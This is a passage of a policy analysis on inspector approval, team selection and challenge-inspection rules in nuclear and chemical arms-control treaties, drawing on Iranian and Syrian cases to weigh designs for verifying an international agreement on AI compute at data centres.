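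Under New START, the now-expired 2010 treaty between the United States and Russia on long-range nuclear weapons, each government sent the other a list of its own citizens to serve as inspectors, because the treaty had no international staff to propose them.

| Rules | Who proposes | Does silence mean consent? | Must the state give reasons? | When does a later objection take effect? | What limits repeated refusal? |
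|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IAEA document, 1960 | Director General | No; 30 days to answer | No | No waiting period | Director General may go to the Board |
| INFCIRC/153 | Director General | No; 30 days to answer | No | No waiting period | Board considers refusals that would impede inspections |
| Additional Protocol | Director General, after Board approval | Yes, after three months | No | No waiting period | No new limit; INFCIRC/153 still applies |
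| Chemical convention | Technical Secretariat | Yes, after 30 days | Optional | After 30 days, and never against a team already announced | Director-General refers the problem to the Executive Council |
| New START | The inspecting government | No; the other side notifies agreement or objection | Only listed grounds count | Prompt recall | The narrow grounds themselves |

The chemical convention's 30-day deadline starts when the state acknowledges the list of inspectors, so a slow acknowledgement delays the deadline, although the state is supposed to reply immediately. The Additional Protocol prevents this delay by treating a notice as received seven days after the IAEA sends it by registered mail.

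An approved inspector may also need a visa. The chemical convention gives states 30 days to issue visas valid for repeated visits over at least two years. The Additional Protocol allows one month from the agency's request and requires visas to be valid for at least a year. Under INFCIRC/153, the state need only act as quickly as possible. Without a firm rule, a state can approve an inspector and then keep them out by refusing a visa, as Syria did with a chemical weapons inspector.

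Waiting periods for approving inspectors would shorten the time available for early inspections under a compute agreement. Under the MIRI draft, inspectors would be needed during the 120-day registration period, while governments move their chip clusters into declared sites. If the international technical body proposed its inspectors on the first day, the Additional Protocol's rules would let a state delay them for about 98 days by not replying, leaving about 22 days for inspections. The chemical convention's timetable, which allows up to 30 days to send the list of inspectors and 30 to answer it, would leave about 60 days.

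Under INFCIRC/153, if the state and the agency can't finish approving inspectors within 30 days of the agreement's entry into force, the agency can use temporarily designated inspectors for the first checks. A compute agreement could similarly let temporary inspectors count chips and leave the approval of people who read training code until later.

### Once the state knows who is coming

The chemical convention's most important protection bars a state from seeking to remove inspectors or their assistants from a team once the Director-General has notified it of an inspection. The notice comes just before the inspection and includes the site, the time of arrival and the names of the inspectors and assistants.

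This works together with the 30-day delay on objections. Suppose a state objects to an inspector on 1 March. The objection takes effect on 31 March, so if the OPCW announces an inspection on 20 March, it can still send that inspector. If the state waits until 20 March to object, the objection applies only to inspections announced after 19 April. A government therefore has to decide which inspectors to reject before it knows when an inspection will happen and what the inspectors will want to see.

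INFCIRC/153 has no such rule. The agency announces a routine inspection either 24 hours or a week ahead, depending on the facility, and the notice lists the inspectors' names. Since the state may object to an inspector at any time, it could see that an expert on uranium enrichment was due at an enrichment plant and reject that person before the visit. The agency may carry out some routine inspections, but not all, without notice, which gives the state no chance to do this.

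An inspector's name on the inspection notice could reveal to a data centre's operator what the inspectors suspect. If the team includes a specialist in splitting one training run across several sites, the operator knows which logs matter. Keeping that specialist off the team for even a few days might be enough to avoid detection, because a large site can complete a prohibited run in hours and then go back to serving customers.

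The protection covers the announced team but not the list from which the OPCW draws it. A state can object to dozens of people when no inspection has been announced and wait for the objections to take effect. The convention requires enough approved inspectors for the OPCW to rotate them. If refusals leave too few, or hamper the OPCW's work in some other way, the Director-General must refer the problem to the Executive Council, a body of member states. The second condition could cover the loss of a skill even when enough inspectors remain.

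### Why American and Soviet inspectors were hard to reject

The United States and the Soviet Union gave each other much less freedom to object to inspectors. START's *Protocol on Inspections and Continuous Monitoring Activities*, part of their 1991 treaty on long-range nuclear weapons, allowed each side to list up to 400 inspectors. The other side could reject only those who faced criminal charges on its territory, who had a criminal conviction, or whom it had previously expelled. It could later demand the recall of an inspector who had broken the inspection rules. New START's *Annex on Inspection Activities* used the same grounds for recalling inspectors, and the treaty allowed each side a list of 300.

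Neither government could object to an inspector's nationality, because every inspector had to be a citizen of the rival state. Past work for an intelligence service was not grounds for rejection either. These rules conceded little, because inspectors counted missiles, read serial numbers and measured objects with a tape while escorts controlled their movements. Hundreds of people could do this work, so rejecting one would have achieved little, and the other side could have retaliated in kind.

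A compute inspectorate could apply these narrow grounds for rejection to inspectors who count chips. It would be much harder to get agreement on them for inspectors who read training code, because those inspectors are scarcer and learn far more.

START's own rules made a similar distinction. Each side could also list up to 300 monitors, who kept continuous watch at missile plants, and the host could reject any of them just for finding them unacceptable. It could reject aircrew on the same ground. The protocol does not give the reasons, but they are probably that a monitor who stays for months has more time to recruit sources or study a plant than an inspector who stays for a day or two, and that one pilot can replace another.

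The MIRI draft's resident auditors resemble START's monitors more than its visiting inspectors, so governments would probably insist on wider rights to reject them.

Even narrow grounds for removing an inspector can be abused. Under both treaties, the inspected state decided whether an inspector had broken the rules, and the other side had to recall that person promptly once notified. A government could therefore remove an inspector by inventing a violation, though it risked losing one of its own inspectors in return.

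### Iran's objections, 2007 to 2023

Iran's safeguards agreement with the IAEA (*The Text of the Agreement Between Iran and the Agency*, 1974) entered into force on 15 May 1974. Iran has used its right under the agreement to object to inspectors in at least three disputes, giving or implying a different reason each time.

In 2007 Iran barred 38 inspectors. The Associated Press (2010) described this as apparent retaliation for sanctions that the UN Security Council had imposed because Iran would not stop enriching uranium. According to the same report, Iran from then on refused inspectors from the Council's five permanent members (the United States, Britain, France, Russia and China) and from Germany, which had supported the sanctions.

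The agency's public reply was mild. *Statement by IAEA Spokesperson, Melissa Fleming on Iran* (2007) said that details of designation were confidential, that the agency was discussing the request with Iran, and that it still had enough approved inspectors to do the work.

On 10 June 2010 Iran objected to two more inspectors, who had reported what they called undeclared nuclear experiments. This time it accused the inspectors of misreporting what they had seen. In *Inspectors in Iran* (2010), the IAEA expressed full confidence in both and insisted that its report of 31 May was entirely accurate.

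In the four years to September 2010, Iran banned more than 40 inspectors. Some Western members of the Board thought this might already violate the safeguards agreement. Yukiya Amano, then the Director General, told reporters that the problem was "not the number of inspectors, but the quality and experience". He said safeguards remained effective, but warned that continued objections would become a problem.

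Amano's reassurance was understandable, since an agency that admits it can't do its job risks causing panic. But the reassurance made it harder to act against Iran. Under paragraph 9 of the model agreement, repeated refusals go to the Board if they would impede inspections, and both Fleming and Amano had said that inspections could continue. An inspectorate in this position can't reassure the public without weakening its case.

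The best-known dispute came on 16 September 2023, when Iran withdrew its approval of several inspectors, having recently removed another. Grossi, Amano's successor, said these inspectors were among the agency's most experienced and had unique knowledge of enrichment technology. He said Iran had in effect removed about a third of the core group of the most experienced inspectors designated for the country, but he did not say how many people were in that group.

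Grossi strongly condemned the decision as disproportionate and unprecedented, and said it affected inspections in a "direct and severe way". He conceded that it was "formally permitted" by Iran's safeguards agreement.

Iran's foreign ministry spokesman, Nasser Kanaani, made the same legal point, citing Article 9 of the agreement, according to *IAEA Inspectors Whose Designation Was Withdrawn by Iran Are French, German*, a report by the Iranian news agency Tasnim. He accused the United States, Britain, France and Germany of abusing the IAEA's Board for political purposes. Three days before the withdrawals, 62 member states had called on Iran to resolve outstanding questions. These included questions about unexplained uranium particles at three undeclared locations, according to Axios' *IAEA*.

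The IAEA's statement did not give the inspectors' nationalities, so the report that they were French and German depends on Tasnim. If that is right, Iran had at some point relaxed its earlier ban on inspectors from those countries. It would also fit the explanation from Kanaani, who cited what governments had done and did not complain about any inspector's conduct. On 19 September the four Western governments demanded that Iran immediately reverse the withdrawals (German Foreign Office, *Joint Statement on Iran's De-Designation of Experienced IAEA Inspectors*, 2023).

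The chemical convention's rules would have helped only a little. Iran appears to have removed inspectors from the approved list rather than from an announced team, so the ban on late removals would not have applied. The 30-day delay would have let the agency send its enrichment experts on one last round of visits, but Iran could still have withdrawn its approval afterwards without giving a reason.

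START's narrow grounds for rejecting inspectors would have blocked far more rejections. They did not include the foreign policy of an inspector's government, so Iran could not have used the reasons attributed to it in 2007 and 2023. In 2010 it might have tried to argue that misreporting broke the inspection rules. But Iran had no inspectors of its own in Washington or Paris who could be rejected in return, and it probably would not have accepted such terms. Since the American and Israeli air strikes of June 2025, its dispute with the agency has gone well beyond individual inspectors.

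An experienced inspectorate official might find the 2010 objection the most troubling, because the inspectors lost their access to Iran after reporting something it disliked. Their colleagues could easily conclude that an awkward finding would end their own assignments. The IAEA's 1960 guide offered a better way to handle such a complaint. A state that disagreed with the inspectors' report could submit its own report to the Board, which allowed it to contest the finding without punishing the inspectors.

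### Ten rejections from a list of thirty

To illustrate Amano's distinction between numbers and experience, suppose a compute inspectorate has 30 inspectors awaiting approval, six of whom are chip specialists, and a state rejects ten.

If the state rejected 10 of the 30 inspectors at random, it would reject two of the six specialists on average, leaving four. If it chose deliberately, it could reject all six specialists and four other people. Twenty inspectors would remain in both cases, so a rule based only on headcount would treat them as equal.

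The inspectorate would have little trouble recognising a deliberate choice. The chance that ten random rejections include all six specialists is

(10 × 9 × 8 × 7 × 6 × 5) / (30 × 29 × 28 × 27 × 26 × 25) ≈ 0.00035,

or about one in 2,800. This would be strong evidence that the state had singled out the specialists, but much weaker evidence that it was cheating. An honest government that wanted to protect its companies' training methods would reject the same six people.

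The remaining 20 inspectors could still count chips and compare serial numbers with the register. They might not notice that somebody had altered the connections between the chips, or that a supposed inference job was really a training run. So a rule on refusals should protect a minimum number of inspectors with each skill, as well as a minimum total.

### Two vetoes in the MIRI draft

The MIRI draft goes further than any of the older rules by requiring two governments to approve the inspectors for a challenge inspection, which is a short-notice visit to a site made because someone suspects a violation. The two governments are the state under inspection and the state that requested the visit. The Coalition Technical Body works with governments to maintain lists of approved inspectors.

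The inspected state approves inspectors to keep out spies, while the requesting state approves them to ensure that the team is competent and not too friendly to the inspected state. But each state's decisions can defeat the other's purpose.

In the example of the list of 30, three of the six specialists could be former employees of American AI companies and the other three of Chinese ones. If China requests an inspection in the United States, the United States could reject the three who worked for Chinese companies, and China could reject the three who worked for American companies because it thinks they might protect their former colleagues. Each government would have made only three objections, all reasonable, but together they would have removed every specialist.

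Scher and colleagues modelled their challenge inspections on the Chemical Weapons Convention but left out its rules on objections. Their article on inspections has no deadline for approving an inspector, no rule for when a state doesn't respond, no list of acceptable grounds for refusal and no limit on refusals. It also doesn't cover whether a state may withdraw its approval once it knows an inspection is coming.

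That omission could undermine the rest of the procedure. The state must open a suspected site within 24 hours of the decision to inspect. If approval applies to a standing list, the technical body can pick a team from the list and send it at once. If it applies to each team, the state can accept the inspection and open the site on time, but still reject every proposed inspector. The reference to lists suggests the first meaning, but a government that wanted to avoid inspection would use the second.

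The draft also leaves a smaller gap by letting the Executive Council propose an inspection based on the technical body's own analysis. No state has requested such an inspection, and the draft does not specify who would then give the second approval.

The veto over inspectors matters least to the United States and China. Both sit on the Executive Council, which must approve every challenge inspection by consensus, so either can already block a visit to its own territory. Countries without a seat, such as India and France, cannot. Rejecting inspectors might be their only way to resist an inspection they considered abusive, so they would have good reason to defend that right and to use it.

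Inspectors may need another state's approval if a site has foreign owners. When one state's facility is in another's territory, the Chemical Weapons Convention requires both states to have accepted the inspectors. If a compute agreement adopted this rule, an inspection requested by the United States at a Chinese-controlled data centre in Malaysia would need a team acceptable to all three governments.

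### Reasonable and unreasonable grounds

Governments can judge conflicts of interest only if they have the relevant information. START's inspector lists contained little more than names, dates and places of birth, and passport numbers. The IAEA provides qualifications, nationality and grade, and the OPCW adds professional experience. None of the three requires details of shareholdings or job offers, which would matter a lot in AI. A compute inspectorate would need to collect these details and update them regularly.

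Past employment at a rival developer would probably be the most common reason for rejecting an inspector. Employment history is easy to check, and the objection is often reasonable, particularly if the inspector left recently or still has friends on the rival's research team. But a ban on everyone who has worked for a rival would exclude much of the available expertise. A narrower rule could keep these inspectors away from training code for a fixed period while still letting them count chips or inspect network cables.

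Future employment is harder to deal with, because nobody can prove that an inspector does not intend to join a competitor. An actual job offer or negotiation is a fair ground for objection, but the possibility of one should not be enough, because it applies to almost everybody with the right skills.

An inspector whose shares create a conflict of interest can resolve it by selling them. The inspectorate should therefore have a chance to arrange a sale before an objection takes effect. It would also have to check for indirect interests, such as unvested shares from a previous job or a spouse's holdings.

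Current work for an intelligence service is a strong reason to reject an inspector for an international body. Given UNSCOM's history, a government would understandably worry about past service too, especially if the person's old agency can still ask for favours. Intelligence work is a weaker reason to reject inspectors whom the United States and China would send to each other, because a ban on intelligence experience might exclude most of the people those governments would want to use.

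Nationality is a poor substitute for evidence about the individual, and excluding a whole country can remove knowledge that is hard to replace. IAEA officials told the Associated Press that experts from the nuclear-armed states had knowledge of weapons research that the agency could not provide through training. AI expertise is similarly concentrated in the United States and China. If each could reject all of the other's nationals from an international inspectorate, much of the best talent could not inspect the two countries that matter most.

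Having published a technical paper on hiding training runs is a qualification for the job. But if a candidate has written a newspaper article accusing the inspected state of running a secret project, the state could fairly ask for somebody else, because the article suggests that the candidate has already made up their mind. Official inspection reports should never be grounds for rejecting an inspector, as Iran's 2010 complaint illustrates.

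### How to limit objections

The simplest remedy is to cap the number of objections, but the cap has to take skills into account. If an inspection needs *s* specialists and a state may have *k* objections in force at once, the list needs at least *s* + *k* specialists. With six specialists on the list and four needed, the cap could be no higher than two. Four specialists would then be guaranteed, the same number that would remain on average after ten random rejections. Under the MIRI draft's double approval, the list would need *s* + 2*k* specialists, or eight in this example.

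The cap should apply to all objections a state has in force, regardless of when it made them. If the cap were instead two new objections a year, a state could exclude all six inspectors in a group within three years, unless they were replaced.

Replacing a rejected inspector with someone equally skilled would help. The IAEA's rules already require the agency to propose an alternative, but not an equally good one, and that would be difficult to promise. Amano complained about the loss of inspectors who knew Iran's facilities. A newcomer with the same qualifications would still need time to learn where things were and what normal operation looked like.

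Replacing a rejected inspector can also be slow. If the inspectorate proposes one specialist at a time and the state takes 30 days to reject each, six rejections take six months, which is enough time for 10,000 H100s to finish a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP. The inspectorate should therefore propose several people at once and keep a reserve of inspectors the state has already approved.

The main advantage of advance approval is that it creates such a reserve. Governments can argue over inspectors before any particular site is under suspicion, and a visit within 24 hours becomes practical. But governments also get months to study the inspectors, and perhaps to recruit or threaten them. Inspectors may also change jobs or buy shares after approval, so the inspectorate would have to report relevant changes.

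Requiring governments to give reasons for rejecting an inspector would be useful mainly if somebody could overrule bad ones. Iran explained its objections in 2010 and 2023, which made its motives clearer but did not get any inspector reinstated. Giving reasons can also reveal secrets. If a government objects to an engineer because of their work on a particular training method, it hints that its own developers use something similar. It would be safer to give the reasons in confidence to a small panel, which could uphold the objection, dismiss it or limit what the inspector may see.

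The panel should not consist of the governments in dispute. The IAEA's rules send repeated refusals to its Board, but in 2023 Iran was protesting against other countries' actions at that Board. The problem would be worse for the MIRI draft's Executive Council in any case involving the United States or China, because the state accused of abusing its right to object could veto the ruling. A few technical experts whom the parties had chosen in advance would be less likely to deadlock, although governments may not want to give them the final say on national security questions.

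Of these remedies, a practical negotiator might start with an approved reserve and a cap for each skill, because neither depends on anyone's motives. The Chemical Weapons Convention's ban on removing members of an announced team belongs with them, since a state could otherwise save its objections until they would do the most damage.

A state would still need an exception for emergencies, since it can't reasonably wait 30 days after catching an inspector copying model weights. START required the prompt recall of inspectors who broke the rules. A compute agreement could allow the same, provided that a reserve inspector with the same skill takes over that day and the inspection continues while the panel examines the accusation.

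## Choosing the team for one inspection

An approved list may contain hundreds of inspectors, but one inspection needs perhaps a dozen, and whoever chooses them largely determines what the team can find out. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, the Director-General, who heads the OPCW's staff, chooses the team, and the inspected state has no vote. Syria nevertheless kept the lead expert of one OPCW team out of the country for more than two years by refusing a visa.

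### The Director-General's choice

Under the Chemical Weapons Convention's *Challenge Inspections Pursuant to Article IX*, only inspectors specially designated by the Director-General may carry out challenge inspections. The Director-General chooses them from the routine inspectors, and states can object to them under the usual procedure. The list must be long enough to allow for absences and rotation, and it must draw on as many parts of the world as possible.

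The OPCW's Director-General decides the size and members of each inspection team based on the request. The team must be no larger than the job requires, and it may not include nationals of the requesting state or the inspected state. The duty to recruit widely applies to the list of inspectors and not to each team, so the OPCW doesn't have to defend each team's mix of nationalities, as UNSCOM had to for its 44-member team in Iraq.

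A small team is easier to escort and learns fewer secrets, but it can't cover for a missing member. Suppose an inspection needs six different specialists, and each has a one-in-ten chance of dropping out because of illness or a visa problem. If these chances are independent, all six will be able to travel 53 percent of the time (0.9⁶). With one substitute for each specialist, the chance of covering all six specialties rises to 94 percent (0.99⁶). The substitutes can wait at headquarters with valid visas, so they don't make the inspection more intrusive. They would help less against a government that deliberately refused both people with the same skill.

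The convention doesn't explain why it excludes nationals of the requesting and inspected states, but the reasons are fairly obvious. A citizen of the requesting state might be gathering intelligence, and a citizen of the inspected state might face pressure at home. The rule still leaves plenty of experts to choose from in chemistry, because many countries train good chemists. But if the United States requested an inspection in China, the rule would exclude both Americans and Chinese, who have much of the expertise in AI.

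The rule would also exclude most native readers of the inspected state's language. The convention calls for qualifications, experience, skill and training, but its rules on choosing the team do not mention languages. In a Chinese data centre, the code comments, maintenance records and staff's answers may all be in Chinese. A compute inspectorate that kept the exclusion would have to start training specialists and technical interpreters from other countries years before it needed them.

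### The requesting state's observer

The requesting state can't have its citizens on the team, but it may propose one of them, or a citizen of a third country, as an observer. The Chemical Weapons Convention's *Consultations, Cooperation and Fact-Finding* allows this only if the inspected state agrees, though that state should accept the observer "as a rule". If the state refuses, the inspectors record the refusal in their final report.

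An accepted observer may stay in touch with their embassy throughout the inspection and make recommendations, which the inspectors follow as far as they see fit. The inspectors must keep the observer informed about the inspection and its findings. The inspected state decides how much of the site the observer may enter, and the requesting state pays for the observer's stay.

Letting the requesting state send an observer seems fair at a chemical plant, since the observer can confirm that the inspectors did their job. At a data centre, though, the observer might represent the government whose companies compete most directly with the operator. Even an observer who never entered the server hall could pass on what the inspectors disclosed, possibly including the FLOP total. Inspected governments would probably refuse observers often, because the only stated consequence is an entry in a report.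 They might accept observers more readily if the briefings covered only procedure, such as which halls the team visited and whether anyone obstructed it.

### Syria refuses one visa

Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013 and declared 1,300 tonnes of chemicals for destruction. Its declaration had gaps, so in 2014 the OPCW created the Declaration Assessment Team to check whether it was accurate and complete. Syria said many of the original documents did not exist or could not be obtained, so the team relied on interviews, site visits, samples and technical meetings with Syrian officials.

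These methods led Syria to disclose more. The OPCW's *Accession of the Syrian Arab Republic to the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2023) reports 24 rounds of consultations up to February 2021 and 17 amendments to the declaration. Syria acknowledged, among other things, another production facility, research on five more warfare agents and several thousand more munitions. But the team had settled only four of the 24 issues it had raised.

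On 21 April 2021 the member states suspended Syria's voting rights in the OPCW because it had not met demands that included declaring the facilities behind chemical attacks in 2017. Nine days later the OPCW began trying to arrange a 25th round for May. Syria did not reply until 16 August, when it proposed October. *Syria escalates non-cooperation over chemical weapons*, on the commentary site al-bab, interprets the obstruction that year as a reaction to the suspension, and the timing is consistent with that.

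In September Syria disclosed that it was refusing a visa to one member of the team, whom later reports identify as the lead technical expert. The OPCW's monthly report *Progress in the Elimination of the Syrian Chemical Weapons Programme* (2021) records the organisation's reply that the expert had been to Syria multiple times over the previous seven years and that Syria had no right to select experts on the OPCW's behalf. The OPCW would not send the team. It offered to meet a Syrian delegation in The Hague for three or four days, but warned that this could not replace visits to Syria.

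Syria's ambassador, Bassam Sabbagh, defended the refusal at the Security Council that October. He accused the expert of lacking objectivity and argued that the OPCW could easily find a replacement, according to the United Nations' *Syria’s Declaration of Compliance Still Not in Accordance with Chemical Weapons Convention*. He also said the team helped Syria present its declaration and had no investigative role.

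The claim about a replacement is doubtful. Another expert might know as much chemistry, but would not remember seven years of conversations with Syrian officials. When a team has to rely on interviews because documents are missing, the person who remembers the earlier answers is especially useful to the team and the most awkward for a government that has changed its story.

Syria also objected to the expert taking part in meetings outside the country. In 2022 the OPCW proposed a smaller round of consultations in Beirut, which didn't require a Syrian visa. According to the United Nations' *Syria’s Declaration on Chemical Weapons Programme Remains Incomplete*, Syria made the expert's exclusion a condition for that meeting too.

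### Letters, small missions and a sudden change of mind

On 20 May 2022 the OPCW proposed to continue by letter, as it had between 2016 and 2019, though it expected less from letters than from visits. Syria agreed on 31 May. In September the OPCW sent a list of declarations and documents it had been requesting since 2019. A year later Syria had supplied nothing that could help close any issue.

The OPCW next sent part of the team, from 17 to 22 January 2023, for what it called limited in-country activities. It reported in February that this group had held no consultations and received no documents. In March Syria agreed to a full round, but again only without the lead expert, so the OPCW sent another reduced team from 12 to 19 April. According to the OPCW's *Progress in the Implementation of Decision C-SS-4/DEC.3* (2023), this second group interviewed people, visited sites and took samples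 at two of them, but did not receive the missing documents either.

Governments disagreed about the value of these visits. In July 2023, Japan's representative told the Security Council that a reduced team without consultations "can never be considered sufficient", while Iran cited the visits as proof of Syria's cooperation (both in the United Nations' *Syria’s Chemical Weapons Declaration Still Inaccurate, Unfinished*). Syria accused the OPCW itself of refusing the 25th round, according to a United Nations summary.

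On 4 October 2023 Syria repeated its conditions. The next day the OPCW sent Syria the results of the April samples, which contained unexpected chemicals, and asked for an explanation by 20 October. The OPCW reported that month that Syria had agreed on 9 October to a full round of consultations without conditions. They took place in Damascus from 30 October to 5 November, with every expert the OPCW wanted. In November the OPCW disclosed that the samples had shown indicators of several undeclared chemical warfare agents.

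The samples probably helped break the deadlock, but Syria may also have wanted to look cooperative before the member states' annual conference, which was due in late November. If so, it did not work very well, since the conference recommended that states stop supplying Syria with certain chemicals and equipment.

The full team's return brought some progress. The OPCW reported that by mid-December Syria had sent amendments concerning two research facilities and information on four unresolved issues. Three more rounds followed in 2024, but UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, still counted 19 unresolved issues at the end of that year.

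Much more came out after President Bashar al-Assad's government fell in December 2024. The OPCW's *Progress in the Elimination of the Syrian Chemical Weapons Programme* (2026) mentions more than 100 additional locations that may have been involved. In May 2026 a team found dozens of undeclared munitions, including aerial bombs and rockets. Asharq Al-Awsat's *«حظر الأسلحة الكيميائية» تشيد بدور دمشق في التخلص من إرث برنامج الأسد* (2026) reports that a Syrian minister told the OPCW's conference in November that the new government had opened sites inspectors previously could not enter.

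Assad's government had therefore left much out of its declaration, but the lead expert's earlier visits had not uncovered these munitions either. Getting one person readmitted had some value, but much less than having a government willing to open the sites.

### Should the OPCW have sent the others?

The main reason to hold out for the full team is that if a government can get one expert removed by offering a visit, it will be tempted to ask for another removal next time. A reduced team may also miss what the absent expert would have noticed, while the government presents the visit as full cooperation.

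But waiting suits an inspected party that wants delay. More than two and a half years passed between the 24th and 25th rounds, and evidence can disappear in that time. In July 2021, before the visa refusal, Syria reported that an attack on a former production facility had destroyed two gas cylinders linked to the 2018 chlorine attack on Douma. The cylinders should have been at another site, 60 kilometres away. A reduced team sent that autumn would have been too late to save them, but their loss illustrates the risk of a long gap.

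The compromise of 2023 was better than either course. The OPCW sent people to do the work that did not require the lead expert, and reserved the consultations for the full team. It obtained samples that strengthened its position without granting Syria a meeting that excluded the expert. Arguably its main mistake was waiting nearly 16 months after the refusal to try this, although the pandemic had made travel harder for part of that time.

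A compute inspectorate would have even more reason to send the available people at once, because operators can overwrite logs and rearrange cables much faster than anyone could clean up a chemical site. A reduced team could count chips, photograph the cabling and place a copy of the logs under joint seal inside the building until the missing specialist arrived. Any time limit on the inspection should pause until then, so that the host can't use it up by delaying the specialist's visa.

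Refusing to send the team without a missing member makes more sense when that person's work is the whole purpose of the visit. If the only question is whether a declared inference job was really a training run, and nobody else can read the code, the others have little to do. Sending them would mainly let the operator claim that it had passed an inspection.

### The people a data centre inspection needs

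*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* treats physical inspection as something governments could use now, but notes that it takes a lot of labour and cannot be continuous. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes several inspection jobs, including matching chips to their unique identifiers, looking for tampering and comparing a site's power use with what its declared chips should draw. Inspectors need further skills to read code and interview staff.

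| Skill | Work at the site | Likely difficulty of finding a replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Chip hardware | Read serial numbers; recognise altered or relabelled chips | Low for counting, high for detecting tampering |
| Networking | Trace cables; find links to other halls and sites | Moderate |
| Training software | Tell from code and logs whether a job was training or inference | Very high |
| Power | Compare expected and measured electricity use | Low |
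| Accounting | Match the register with purchase, delivery and disposal records | Low |
| Interpretation | Translate interviews, logs and documents accurately | High if the interpreter must understand AI and come from a third country |

A power engineer can find large discrepancies in a site's electricity use but not small ones. If the engineer can predict the electricity use of a site with 100,000 chips to within 5 percent, about 5,000 undeclared chips could go unnoticed. The engineer could also help look for the hidden rooms that Baker and colleagues worry about, since chips behind a false wall still need cables and cooling.

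The accountant's work is hard to do without. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) notes that inspectors can confirm that the right chips are present only if they have a record of which chips should be there. It also describes a 2026 American indictment of three men affiliated with the server maker Super Micro for allegedly conspiring to smuggle chips to China. One defendant allegedly impersonated an assistant from the facility's local law firm during an inspection. The paper recommends checking the credentials of company representatives on arrival against details submitted in advance. A team member who knows the local language and business customs would have a better chance of noticing an impostor.

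The software specialist is the hardest to replace. Baker and colleagues give the example of an AI company that claims to have spent $1 billion worth of compute on weather simulations. An accountant can confirm that the company paid for the compute, and an engineer can confirm that the chips were busy. But checking that the chips ran weather simulations takes someone who can tell them apart from training runs in code and logs.

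An inspectorate could depend less on the specialists a government is most likely to refuse if those specialists wrote tests in advance for less experienced colleagues to run. This would help with routine cases, but an operator who learned what the tests covered could find ways to evade them.

### Checking a sample of 100,000 chips

If a pair of inspectors needs 15 minutes to check one chip, checking every chip at a site with 100,000 would take them 25,000 hours. That is more than eight years of eight-hour days without a day off, so they have to check a sample. Scher and colleagues suggest that international inspectors likewise check only a limited number of sales records.

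Suppose 1 percent of the chips, or 1,000, are not as declared. They might be missing, of a different model or altered. The inspectors choose chips at random from the register, and each check always reveals whether the chip is as declared. The chance that one check finds nothing wrong is then 0.99, so the chance that *n* checks find at least one irregular chip is

1 − 0.99ⁿ.

To reach 95 percent, the inspectors need 299 checks (298 if they never check the same chip twice). The size of the site hardly matters. At a site with a million chips, 1 percent of them irregular, they would still need 299.

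The size of the team matters a great deal. One pair makes four checks an hour and 32 in an eight-hour day.

| Pairs of inspectors | Checks in two days | Chance of finding an irregular chip | Checks in three days | Chance of finding an irregular chip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two | 128 | 72% | 192 | 85% |
| Four | 256 | 92% | 384 | 98% |

Four pairs would complete 299 checks on the third day, while two pairs would need until the fifth. The Chemical Weapons Convention limits a challenge inspection to 84 hours unless the inspected state agrees to more. Two pairs working eight hours a day could not reach 95 percent confidence within that time. The "smallest sufficient team" therefore depends on how small a violation the inspectors must find and how sure they need to be. Negotiators should settle both numbers before they argue about team size.

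The model's assumptions favor the inspectors. It covers only the identity of registered chips, not their use, and no number of these checks would find an undeclared cluster in another room. It also assumes a fairly large violation. If only 16 of the 100,000 chips were irregular, four pairs would have a 4 percent chance of finding one in two days.

It also assumes that inspectors pick each chip independently and that nobody moves or relabels chips during the two days. Walking to a different rack for every check is tedious, so a team might check all eight chips in one server before moving on. If the irregular chips filled whole servers, 256 checks made this way would amount to only 32 independent choices, and the chance of finding an irregular chip would fall from 92 to about 28 percent.

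Finding an irregular chip does not prove cheating. If an honest operator had made clerical errors in 1 percent of its entries, four pairs of inspectors would expect to find two or three of those errors in two days.

The assumption that every check succeeds matters most when choosing the team, because recognising a skilfully altered chip is harder than reading a serial number. If ordinary inspectors recognised only one in ten of the altered chips they checked, four pairs of them would have a 23 percent chance of finding one in two days. Two pairs of hardware experts who recognised every altered chip they checked would have a 72 percent chance in the same time.

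## Ordering an inspection, entering the country and limiting delay

Someone must have the authority to send inspectors, and they must arrive while there is still evidence to find. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, any member state can request a challenge inspection, and the inspection is then very hard to stop, but no state has ever requested one.

### Who can order an inspection and who can stop it

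A member state that suspects another of violating the Chemical Weapons Convention sends its inspection request to the OPCW's Director-General and Executive Council at the same time. The inspection goes ahead unless the Council votes to stop it within 12 hours. The Council may do so only if it considers the request frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the convention's scope, and only by a three-quarter majority of all its members. Neither the requesting state nor the inspected state may take part in the decision.

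Tucker (2002), in *The Conduct of Challenge Inspections Under the Chemical Weapons Convention*, the proceedings of a workshop of 28 experts, says that 31 of the Council's 41 members must vote against an inspection to block it. Not voting therefore has the same effect as voting for the inspection. If both states in the dispute sit on the Council, neither can vote, and the inspection cannot be blocked if any nine of the other 39 members are absent.

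The MIRI draft reverses this presumption. Either the United States or China can veto any inspection, and the council has no deadline for deciding.

Scher and colleagues defend consensus as a general rule, not specifically for inspections. They want to centralise as little as possible and leave governments their autonomy, and they expect powerful states to join only if the agreement serves their security. They also think consensus will protect the agreement from short-term pressure to weaken it. That last argument holds for the training limits, because no government can loosen them alone, but not for inspections, because a deadlock keeps the suspected site closed.

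The draft partly makes up for this by letting the United States and China each run a separate verification effort using its own intelligence services. The parties would also promise not to interfere with one another's satellites and other remote surveillance. Andersson Sundén and colleagues found ten such promises and seven bans on concealment in their treaty database, and all 17 were in bilateral treaties. They think a similar promise in a multilateral AI treaty would be new and useful.

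Neither power could veto the other's satellites, but satellites can't show what chips are computing, so inspectors would need to go inside suspected undeclared sites. The veto matters most there, because inspectors would already have access to declared sites but could enter undeclared ones only if both governments agreed. A government that was convinced by its own intelligence but couldn't get an inspection could still act alone, which is dangerous. The draft allows a party to take "protective actions", including military strikes, as a last resort, and the council reviews them only afterwards.

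If a council of two copied the convention's voting rule, neither the United States nor China could vote in a dispute between them, so every request would go ahead. That may be acceptable, because the draft caps challenge inspections at 20 a year in any one party's territory, which limits harassment without a veto. New START similarly let each side carry out up to 18 inspections a year without a vote, although only at declared sites.

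The US and Chinese governments would both dislike letting the other pick any building in their country to inspect 20 times a year, but they might accept fewer inspections. Five inspections a year that nobody can veto would probably deter cheating better than 20 that either government can block.

### Why governments have not used challenge inspections

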